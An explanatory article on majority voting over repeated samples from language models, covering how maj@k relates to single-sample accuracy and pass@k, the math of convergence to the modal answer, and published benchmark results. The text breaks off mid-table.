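# Majority voting over repeated samples (maj@k): what it reveals about a model's capability and where its gains stop

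## Repeated sampling and the majority vote

Majority voting selects one answer from many attempts by the same language model. An evaluator asks the model the same question k times and grades only the most common final answer. Researchers call the resulting accuracy maj@k, though some papers use cons@k or consensus@k. Voting needs no further training and no answer key, yet it often raises a score by several points, and on some tests of the early 2020s by more than fifteen. It is harder to tell whether these gains reflect ability that a single answer had hidden, because that depends on how the model comes to give different answers to the same question.

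### How one question gets several answers

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model computes a score at each step for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text. These steps repeat on the longer text until the answer ends.

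Greedy decoding, the simplest method, always picks the most probable token, so in principle it produces the same text every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Temperature controls how random the draw is. A low temperature concentrates probability on the tokens that were already most likely, and near zero, sampling becomes practically greedy. Raising the temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn.

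One different token can change a whole answer, because every later token depends on it. In a word problem, one sample may begin by adding two distances and another by subtracting them. The two solutions may end in different totals, or they may reach the same total by different routes, which is the case voting relies on. Greedy decoding removes most of this variation, but not all of it on a commercial service. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces what remains to server load, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together and therefore how the arithmetic is rounded.

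Under fixed settings, a model has some probability of giving each possible final answer to a question. These probabilities are its answer distribution for that question, and the most probable answer is the mode.

### Three scores from the same eight answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a question about a cyclist who stops twice on a 60-mile trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops, which is 25 miles. Suppose a model answers eight times and gives 25, 40, 25, 45, 25, 40, 5 and 35 (these votes are invented).

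Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the average chance that one sampled answer is correct. Three of the eight samples are correct, so the estimate is 37.5%. Pass@k, or coverage, counts a question as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, so pass@8 is 1 here. Maj@8 uses the answer with the most votes. The answer 25 has three votes, 40 has two, and the others have one each. Since 25 is correct, maj@8 is also 1. Three of eight votes is not a strict majority (more than half), but majority voting normally requires only a plurality (more votes than any other answer).

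The same eight answers would score differently if another answer were the correct one:

| Correct answer | Votes for it | Single-sample accuracy | pass@8 | maj@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 37.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 45 | 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Voting raises the chance of a correct answer from 37.5% to 100% in the first row and lowers it from 25% to zero in the second. A vote can only select an answer that appears among the samples, so maj@k never exceeds pass@k on the same samples.

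Eight samples also give estimates for smaller k, by averaging over every possible subset. There are 28 ways to take two of the eight answers, and 10 of them contain no 25, so pass@2 is 18/28, about 64%. For maj@3, with ties broken at random, the same kind of count gives 25/56, about 45%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use this subset method for pass@k. With n samples, of which c are correct, their estimate for one question is

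pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They drew 200 samples per problem, because scoring exactly k samples gives a noisy figure. The tempting shortcut of 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is biased; for pass@2 in the example it gives 61% instead of 64%.

Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, along with 164 programming problems that come with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% when it was enough for any of 100 samples to pass. They interpret pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle with access to the tests. The score is much lower without the oracle. Codex-S, a further-trained version, produced a passing program within 100 samples on 77.5% of the problems, but solved only 44.5% when the sample with the highest average log-probability per token was submitted.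 A unit test is a verifier, meaning anything that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one without the answer key. High coverage is useful to someone who has a verifier. Majority voting is for cases where nobody can check the candidates but one still has to be chosen.

### What evaluators use the scores for

These metrics are mostly reported on benchmarks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised suite of curated datasets, specific tasks and predefined success metrics. For multiple-choice questions with c options each, the guessing baseline is the average score from uniform random guessing, which is 1/c, or 25% with four options. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026),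 new capability benchmarks regularly appear, get gamed and saturate.

Capability elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task, so that an evaluation does not understate what the model can do. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and tool use as elicitation techniques. Voting is another, and it requires little beyond more compute. Evaluators should report the technique they used along with the result. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that leaves out how the performance was elicited is really a claim about a testing configuration. The first well-known scores from voting show how much one model's results can differ between two configurations.

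### Self-consistency

Wang and colleagues, at Google Research, started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The usual practice was to decode one such chain greedily. Their method, self-consistency, instead samples many chains and keeps the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They hypothesized that a hard problem usually allows several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. The method depends entirely on this hypothesis, because counting answers can't reveal a mistake that many chains share.

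They tested the language models UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), PaLM (540 billion) and two versions of GPT-3, without training any of them further. Each run sampled 40 answers per question, and the reported scores are averages over ten runs. The temperature was 0.5 for UL2 and LaMDA and 0.7 for the rest. For the smallest and the largest model, accuracy in per cent changed as follows:

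| Task | UL2, greedy | UL2, vote of 40 | PaLM, greedy | PaLM, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 4.1 | 7.3 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 12.6 | 19.4 | 79.0 | 86.6 |
| AQuA (maths, multiple-choice) | 23.6 | 26.9 | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 10.7 | 15.0 | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 51.4 | 55.7 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 53.3 | 54.9 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
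| ARC-Challenge (science) | 42.9 | 49.5 | 85.2 | 88.7 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.8 | 70.8 |
| Coin flip (heads up or not) | 50.4 | 50.5 | 88.2 | 91.2 |

PaLM's gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K became the best-known result, and the newer of the two GPT-3 versions gained the same amount, from 60.1% to 78.0%. The largest gain in the main experiments was LaMDA's on MultiArith, from 51.8% to 75.7%. In a side experiment, PaLM gained slightly more on GSM8K when prompted without worked examples, from 43.0% to 69.2%. UL2 scored zero on the last-letter task, both under greedy decoding and with a majority vote over 40 samples. On the coin-flip task, it scored at the guessing rate of 50% before and after the vote.

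The baseline in these experiments is greedy decoding, not a single sampled answer. For UL2 on AQuA, the paper reports 19.7% accuracy for one sampled answer, 23.6% for greedy decoding and 26.9% for the vote. Voting therefore gains 7.2 points over a typical sample but only 3.3 over greedy decoding. In other papers, "the gain from voting" may refer to either difference.

Wang and colleagues ran several side experiments to find out where the gain came from. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 17.1% with greedy decoding. Voting over 40 sampled solutions raised this to 27.7%, while voting over greedy solutions from 40 different orderings of the prompt's worked examples raised it only to 19.2%. When the prompt used bare equations instead of sentences, voting raised accuracy only from 5.0% to 6.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such short solutions leave little room for variety. Voting also compensated for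 errors in the prompt. Wrong numbers in the worked examples lowered greedy accuracy to 14.9%, but voting raised it to 23.4%, above the greedy score with the correct prompt.

They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated with accuracy, so a low share could be used as a sign that the model was uncertain. To limit computation, they advised starting with five or ten samples, which gave most of the gain in most cases.

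### Minerva

Voting became part of a headline result later in 2022, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM models of three sizes further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and called the resulting models Minerva. Their main test was MATH, a set of 12,000 middle-school and high-school problems on which the best published score had been 6.9%. They wrote the voted score as maj1@k, where the 1 means that only the most common answer counts. Most later papers omit the 1.

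| Model | MATH, one greedy answer | MATH, voted | GSM8K, one greedy answer | GSM8K, voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 25.4% (k = 256) | 16.2% | 28.4% (k = 100) |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6% | 43.4% (k = 256) | 52.4% | 68.5% (k = 100) |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% (k = 64) | 58.8% | 78.5% (k = 40) |

The middle-sized Minerva model with voting beat the largest one without it by almost ten points on MATH, though it wrote 256 solutions to every problem. The largest model scored 33.6% without voting and 50.3% with it, so either figure could be read as "what Minerva can do", even though both come from the same weights.

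Another gain in the paper is harder to attribute to voting. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the largest model scored 63.9% without voting and 75.0% with a majority vote over 16 samples. The model wrote out its reasoning in the voted samples, but the score without voting came from directly picking the highest-scoring option. The 11-point gain therefore combines the effects of voting and reasoning, which can't be separated using these two scores alone.

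The 62B model's coverage was far above its voted score. At least one of its 256 samples had the right final answer on 84.5% of the MATH problems. Some of those samples reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and after inspecting some of these cases, Lewkowycz and colleagues put the share of problems with a sound solution at more than 68%. On roughly a quarter of the benchmark, then, the model wrote a sound solution in at least one sample but the majority vote gave a different answer.

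### The question these scores raise

The models in both papers are now outdated, and later results are much less uniform. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on a 500-problem version of MATH with one sample per problem and 99.6% with 15, though a second model picked the consensus answer instead of a plain vote count. On tasks where a model takes a series of actions, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports gains of zero to two points, because an early wrong step tends to lead the whole run to a wrong answer.

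Voting can also do harm. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two very small models with majority votes over five samples. An oracle that chose for each question whether to vote or take a single answer was 1.09 to 1.74 times as accurate as always voting, so the vote must have overturned some correct single answers.

Voting can therefore raise a score a great deal, barely change it, or hide correct answers that the model did produce. When does a higher voted score mean that an evaluator has found more of a model's capability, and when is there nothing for voting to reveal?

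## What voting does to a single question

The result of a majority vote on a single question depends on the number of samples and the model's answer distribution. Single-sample accuracy is only the probability of the correct answer, which does not by itself determine the result. If a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time, a large enough vote may get one right every time and the other never.

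### Two possible answers

The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, which the Marquis de Condorcet analysed in his jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each juror independently reaches the right verdict with probability p. If p is above one half, a majority of the jurors is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If p is below one half, the majority's chance of being right falls toward 0 as the jury grows.

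A language model's samples take the place of the jurors, and p becomes the single-sample accuracy on the question. For an odd number of samples,

maj@k = Σ C(k, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(k − i), summed over i from (k + 1)/2 to k.

Each term is the probability that exactly i of the k samples are correct, and the sum runs from a bare majority to a unanimous vote. For three samples, the sum is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so a success rate of p = 0.6 gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

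| Samples | maj@k at p = 0.6 | maj@k at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% |

Adding samples two at a time shows why accuracy keeps moving in the same direction. Two more samples change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote and both new samples go to the other. At p = 0.6, a vote of three stands at 2–1 for the correct answer with probability 0.432, and both new samples are wrong with probability 0.16, which lowers accuracy by 6.9 points. The vote stands at 2–1 for the wrong answer with probability 0.288, and both new samples are correct with probability 0.36, which raises accuracy by 10.4 points. The difference is the 3.5-point rise in the table. At every k, the ratio of gains to losses is p/(1 − p), so accuracy rises with each added pair if p is above one half and falls if it is below.

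If a random draw breaks ties, voting over an even number of samples scores exactly the same as voting over one fewer, so voting over two samples is no more accurate than taking a single answer.

The theorem assumes independent votes. Real jurors hear the same lawyers and talk to each other, so they often make the same errors. Samples from a language model come closer to the assumption, because under fixed settings each one is a fresh draw from the same answer distribution. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this with five separate sessions in which a small model answered 500 maths problems 256 times each. A problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce, and they estimated the correlation among attempts at the same problem at about 0.0007. A misreading that most samples share lowers p for that question without breaking independence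 in this sense, and if p falls below one half, voting makes the score worse.

### Many possible answers

Most questions allow more than two answers, and then it matters how the model distributes its errors. Take a question that a model answers correctly with probability 0.4. In one version, the errors scatter over six wrong answers with probability 0.1 each. In the other, they all gather on one wrong answer, which then has probability 0.6. With random tie-breaking, the scores are:

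| Samples | maj@k, errors scattered | maj@k, errors gathered | pass@k, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 47.2% | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 31.7% | 92.2% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With three samples, at least two are correct 35.2% of the time in either version. In the scattered version, another 36% of cases give three different answers, one of them correct. The random draw then picks the correct one a third of the time, which adds 12 percentage points to the accuracy.

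Strict majority and plurality give different results here. The correct answer's chance of getting more than half of the votes is the same in both versions, 31.7% at five samples, and falls towards zero as samples are added. The whole improvement in the scattered version comes from cases where the correct answer wins with fewer than half of the votes. An evaluator who required a strict majority would end up with no answer on that version. To win a large vote, the correct answer only has to be more probable than its strongest rival. A probability above one half ensures this but isn't necessary.

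Both kinds of question occur with real models. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) lists vote counts for every problem of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B solved problem 13 in only 17 of 85 samples (20%), yet the correct answer, 204, was still its most common one. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4-reasoning solved problem 22 in 45 of 160 samples (28%), but majority voting would still pick the wrong answer there because the model gave 60671 more often, although that number is too large to be a valid answer.

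Wang and colleagues hypothesize that mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, and these two cases differ in whether that is true. This can vary from question to question, even for the same model.

### Why the vote converges to the mode

The limits in both tables follow from a general result. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, describe it as a direct extension of Condorcet's theorem and credit the step to more than two answers to List and Goodin (2001). The proof needs only a few steps:

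1. Call the probability of the mode p₁ and that of the runner-up p₂, and assume that the gap between them, δ = p₁ − p₂, is greater than zero.
2. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. This is the law of large numbers.
3. Once every share is within δ/2 of its probability, the mode has more than p₁ − δ/2 of the votes and every other answer has less than p₂ + δ/2. These two numbers are equal, so the mode is in the lead.
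4. The chance that all shares are this close to their probabilities tends to 1. The chance that the vote returns the mode therefore tends to 1 as well.

The proof doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so as k grows, accuracy on the question approaches 100% if the mode is correct and zero if it is wrong. When the mode is wrong and there are three or more possible answers, accuracy can rise at small k before it falls. If two answers are exactly tied as the most likely, the vote remains a coin toss between them however many samples the evaluator draws.

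Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. With a true success rate of p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows for any p above zero. If the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong but it has a small chance of answering correctly, more samples push pass@k towards 1 and maj@k towards 0.

As k grows, maj@k averaged over a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal-hit rate. More samples cannot raise this limit. Raising it requires changing the model's answer distribution, for example with a different prompt or more training.

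The mode is the most probable final answer, which may differ from the answer given by the most probable chain of reasoning. In its version of the theorem, *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability of an answer as the total probability of all the chains that lead to it. Suppose a model writes one chain with probability 0.3 that ends in 40, and two others with probability 0.2 each that both end in 25. The most probable chain gives 40, but the vote will settle on 25, which has a total probability of 0.4. Voting can therefore beat a method that follows a single likely path, such as greedy decoding.

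### How many samples it takes

The gap between the mode and the runner-up largely determines how fast the vote settles. Wu and colleagues prove that with k samples, the chance of missing the mode is at most

|A| · exp(−kδ²/2),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. To get there, they follow the mode's lead over one rival. Each sample raises the lead by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged, and for the runner-up the average change is δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded quantities can stray from its average, gives exp(−kδ²/2) as the most that the chance of losing to this rival can be. Multiplying by |A| covers all the rivals together.

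The exponential makes the chance of an error shrink quickly once k is large compared with 1/δ². The bound is very loose, though, because Wu and colleagues let A contain every string up to a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of up to five tokens, |A| is about 10²⁵. For a mode at 0.40 and a runner-up at 0.30, the bound then requires about 12,000 samples to find the mode 95% of the time, compared with 600 if it counted only one rival.

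Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, obtain a tighter exponential bound by replacing δ²/2 with (√p₁ − √p₂)². The improvement is greatest when the ratio of p₁ to p₂ is large, as with 0.40 and 0.10. They also prove that if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that the vote is right falls at least exponentially with the number of samples.

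The Minerva paper contains a rougher but more practical rule. When an answer has probability p, its share of k votes has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k). Lewkowycz and colleagues require that the mode's expected share minus two standard deviations is still above the runner-up's expected share plus two standard deviations:

p₁ − 2√(p₁(1 − p₁)/k) > p₂ + 2√(p₂(1 − p₂)/k).

Moving the probabilities to one side and the roots to the other gives √k · (p₁ − p₂) > 2 · (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))). Squaring both sides then gives

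k > 4 · (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The formula in the paper omits the square on the sum of the roots. At probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, the roots are 0.490 and 0.458, their sum squared is 0.899, and the rule requires about 360 samples, compared with 379 without the square. The roots are largest when both probabilities are close to one half, and the rule then simplifies to k > 4/δ². By this measure, 64 samples can separate two answers only if their probabilities differ by at least 0.25.

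That rule is also conservative, because it adds the two standard deviations as if both shares had to be off at once. A more direct estimate uses the lead itself. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give its variance per sample as p₁ + p₂ − δ², which is 0.69 in this example. After k samples, the lead averages 0.1k, with a standard deviation of √(0.69k). Under a normal approximation, the mode is ahead 95% of the time at about 190 samples and 99% of the time at 360. With 64 samples, the vote finds the mode about 83% of the time. These figures assume that all other answers are too rare to win.

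The following table compares the four methods for three pairs of probabilities. It gives the number of samples each one asks for against a single rival, with a 95% chance of finding the mode as the target for all but the two-standard-deviation rule:

| Mode and runner-up | Bound using δ²/2 | Bound using square roots | Two-standard-deviation rule | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 150 | 149 | 96 | about 67 |
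| 0.40 and 0.30 | 600 | 418 | 360 | about 190 |
| 0.40 and 0.10 | 67 | 30 | 28 | about 13 |

Under all four methods, halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. A vote can therefore settle after a dozen samples on one question and remain open after hundreds on another. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan divided the squared gap by the variance of the lead and found that this ratio was generally lower and more variable on harder problems. The vote thus tends to need the most samples on the hardest problems.

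The Minerva results fit this pattern. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the models needed only 16 samples to reach 97% of the accuracy they reached with many more. On the harder MATH problems, they needed 64. Wu and colleagues saw the same difference between the two benchmarks with other models. They suggest that a model may put most of its probability on the correct answer to an easy problem but spread it over several answers to a hard one.

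### Where measured votes level off

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observed the plateau early, in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried to pick a single answer, either by majority vote or with reward models (models trained to score answers). Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was less than one point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

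Bay and Yearick connected the plateau to the mode, which Brown and colleagues had not done two years earlier, and they used some of the same data. On GSM8K, the same Llama model had a single-sample accuracy of 77%. Its majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 87%, while its coverage reached 100%.

Their most informative data come from a public log of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model. It contains 256 complete answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, at a temperature of 0.8. Single-sample accuracy was about 27%. The vote rose to 45% by about 64 samples and barely moved after that, while coverage reached 88% by the 256th. Only 20% of the problems had a correct answer in more than half of the samples. These figures divide the benchmark into four groups:

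| Kind of problem | Share of MATH-500 | Effect of a larger vote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in more than half of the samples | 20% | Settles on the correct answer |
| Correct answer most common, but in no more than half | 25% | Settles on the correct answer |
| Correct answer present, but another one more common | 43% | Settles on a wrong answer |
| No correct answer in 256 samples | 12% | Settles on a wrong answer |

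More than half of the voted score thus comes from problems that the model usually gets wrong. Voting still gets them right because the wrong samples are spread across different answers. If the wrong samples on each problem had all given the same answer, the voted score would have levelled off at 20%, below the accuracy of a single sample.

Bay and Yearick also measured how concentrated the answers were by squaring each answer's probability, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is 10 for ten equally likely answers and lower if some are more likely than others. The median over the 500 problems was about 13. They suggest this effective number of answers as a rough guide to how many samples a vote needs, but it isn't a safe one because it doesn't show how close the top two answers are. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the effective number is about two,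 but it takes almost 7,000 samples to pick the more probable one 95% of the time.

The 45% is an estimate of how often the model's most probable answer is correct. With 256 samples, the most common answer in the log may not be the most probable one if the top answers have similar probabilities, and the model might produce a correct answer to some of the problems in the last row after a few thousand attempts.

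Komiyama and colleagues measured the same limit for newer models. For GPT-OSS-20B at its medium reasoning setting, they collected at least 80 answers per question on four benchmarks. Two are the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, with 30 problems each. The others are MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts. Voted accuracy was still rising between 10 and 100 samples on all four. In a separate comparison, they drew five answers per question and repeated this 16 times. In per cent, the results were:

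| Benchmark | One sample, full collection | Random pick from five | Vote of five | Correct answer among the five | Estimated limit of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 91.3 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4 | 76.3 | 85.4 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 86.0 | 72.2 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 |

The random pick is the fairer baseline for the vote of five, since both use the same answers. Relative to that baseline, the vote of five closed about half of the gap to the limit on GPQA Diamond and more than four fifths of it on AIME 2024. On every benchmark except MATH-500, five samples contained a correct answer more often than an unlimited vote would return one. The difference is largest on GPQA Diamond, where each question has only four options, so a few guesses will often include the right one.

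Because most questions settle early, Komiyama and colleagues propose sampling only until the leading answer is statistically clear. With this method, GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500 needed an average of three samples per question to match a fixed vote of ten, and about ten to match a fixed vote of 100.

Their estimated limits are uncertain for the same reason as the Llama log's, and more so because they rest on fewer samples. AIME 2025 had 85 samples per problem, which by the two-standard-deviation rule is enough to separate any two answers only if the gap between them is about 0.22 or more. The competition has only 30 problems, so misjudging the mode on one of them would move the estimate by 3.3 points.

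GPT-OSS-20B reached 90% on those 30 problems because the correct answer won the vote on 27 of them. It had more than half of the samples on 25 problems and was the most common answer without a majority on two. On another two problems, the correct answer lost with 3 and 14 of the 85 votes, and on the last problem it never appeared. Only two of the 27 wins therefore depended on the wrong answers being scattered, compared with more than half for the small Llama model on MATH-500.

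## What voting does to a whole benchmark

A benchmark score is an average over questions. As the number of samples in the vote grows, accuracy moves towards 100% on some questions and towards zero on others, at different speeds. The overall score can therefore rise, fall or hardly change. It can also change direction partway. For example, a vote over five samples can score higher than both a single answer and a vote over fifty.

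### The effect of two more votes

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives an exact account of these curves. It covers votes that count only as right or wrong and need a strict majority to win, which is how voting works on any question with two possible answers. As in the single-question case, two extra votes matter only when one side leads by a single vote. Take a question with success rate p and a vote of odd size k, and let m = (k + 1)/2, the smallest number of votes that makes a majority. The extra pair can do two things:

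- It rescues a lost vote if m − 1 of the k samples are correct and both new ones are too. The probability of this is C(k, m) · p^(m+1) · (1 − p)^m.
- It overturns a won vote if exactly m samples are correct and both new ones are wrong. The probability of this is C(k, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(m+1).

The change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

maj@(k+2) − maj@k = C(k, m) · [p(1 − p)]^m · (2p − 1).

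The factor 2p − 1 sets the direction because it is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below, however many samples are in the vote.

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 1/4 when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Its exponent m grows with the number of samples, so the changes shrink quickly on a question where p is far from one half and slowly where p is near it. In a large vote, each added pair of samples has about 4p(1 − p) times the effect of the previous pair. That ratio is 0.64 for a success rate of 0.8 and 0.84 for a success rate of 0.3.

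### A score that rises and then falls

In one of Liu's examples, a model has a success rate of 0.8 on 60% of a benchmark's questions and 0.3 on the other 40%. Its single-sample accuracy is 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.600.

For the step from one vote to three, m is 1. An easy question gains 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.096, and a hard one loses 0.3 · 0.7 · 0.4 = 0.084. Weighted by their shares of the benchmark, the gain is 0.058 and the loss is 0.034, so the score rises to 0.624. For the step from three to five, m is 2 and C(3, 2) is 3. An easy question now gains only 0.046, while a hard one loses 0.053. The score still rises because there are more easy questions, but by less than 0.007, to 0.630. At the next step the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, and after that the losses are larger.

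| Votes | Questions at 0.8 | Questions at 0.3 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 63.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 62.8% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 5.0% | 61.7% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 1.7% | 60.7% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

By nine votes, accuracy on the easy questions has made nine tenths of its eventual gain, while accuracy on the hard ones has fallen by only two thirds of its eventual loss. The easy questions settle first because 0.8 is further from one half than 0.3 is, not because they are easy. With 60% of the questions at 0.2 and 40% at 0.7, the hard questions settle first and the curve is the mirror image. It starts at 40.0%, drops to 37.0% at five votes and climbs back to 40.0%. An evaluator who stopped at five votes would conclude that voting hurts on this benchmark, while one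 who went on to hundreds would find no effect.

The return to 60% is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. The starting score is the average success rate, whereas the limit is the share of questions with a success rate above one half, and here both happen to be 60%. Although the score is the same, the model could get any question right or wrong with one sample, but with a very large vote it gets the same 60% right each time.

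### Five curves from the same starting point

A benchmark's single-sample accuracy reveals very little about the curve that follows. Liu constructs five sets of questions that all start at 75%. The formula gives these scores, in per cent:

| Curve | Questions and their success rates | 1 vote | 3 votes | 9 votes | 25 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75% at 1, 25% at 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
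| Fast drop | 61.6% at 1, 38.4% at 0.35 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Dip, then gain | 59.6% at 1, 19.6% at 0.60, 20.7% at 0.17 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Rise, then fall | 68.3% at 0.92, 31.5% at 0.38, 0.2% at 1 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 75.6 | 71.9 | 68.5 |
| Slow rise | 49.0% at 1, 51.0% at 0.51 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 100 |

The "dip, then gain" and "slow rise" benchmarks both score 76.5% with 25 votes, but the first is within three points of its limit and the second is more than 23 points below its limit. Half of the questions in "slow rise" have a success rate barely above one half, and voting needs thousands of samples to answer them reliably.

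A benchmark's score can also never fall even though voting lowers accuracy on many of its questions. Equal numbers of questions with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 average 50% at any vote size. Such pairs cancel, so the curve depends only on the questions left over at each distance from one half. If the questions above one half are at least as numerous as those below at every distance, the score never falls, and each added pair of votes raises it by no more than the previous pair did. The score can change direction only if the questions above one half outnumber those below at one distance and are outnumbered at another. With a finite number of distinct success rates, the score eventually stops changing direction, and the uncancelled questions closest to one half determine whether it rises or falls from then on. Liu also constructs a benchmark with infinitely many success rates whose score changes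 direction infinitely often, though the rises and falls of any such curve add up to at most 50 points.

### Curves from real models

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, first described this behaviour in language models. They studied plain voting and a version that filters the answers before counting them. With GPT-3.5 on the physics questions of MMLU, voted accuracy first rose and then fell as they added calls. They attributed this to a mixture of difficulties, because voting improves accuracy on easy questions and reduces it on hard ones. For a benchmark with two kinds of question, they worked out when accuracy rises, falls or changes direction. Their work already contains the formula for two added votes. They also fitted a model of the curve that predicted performance well enough to choose the best number of calls. MMLU questions have more than two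 options, so accuracy on a single question can rise and then fall, and the mixture may not fully explain the change in direction.

More recent work finds the same split between easy and hard questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorts questions into five groups by the model's accuracy on each. Voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones, and the overall gain is positive only because easy questions dominate the sample. Voting may therefore not raise the score on a benchmark made up mostly of hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowers small models' accuracy on most problems in a hard science benchmark.

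The clearest recent example of a turn involves a model acting as a judge. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked models whether a research report or a coding agent's log satisfied a given requirement, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Since each verdict is yes or no, Liu's formula applies directly. Six judges gave nine verdicts per item at temperature 1, on a fixed fifth of the benchmark. On research reports, all six scored slightly better with nine votes than with one, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. On coding logs, which average almost 50,000 tokens, the score changed as follows, in points relative to one vote:

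| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
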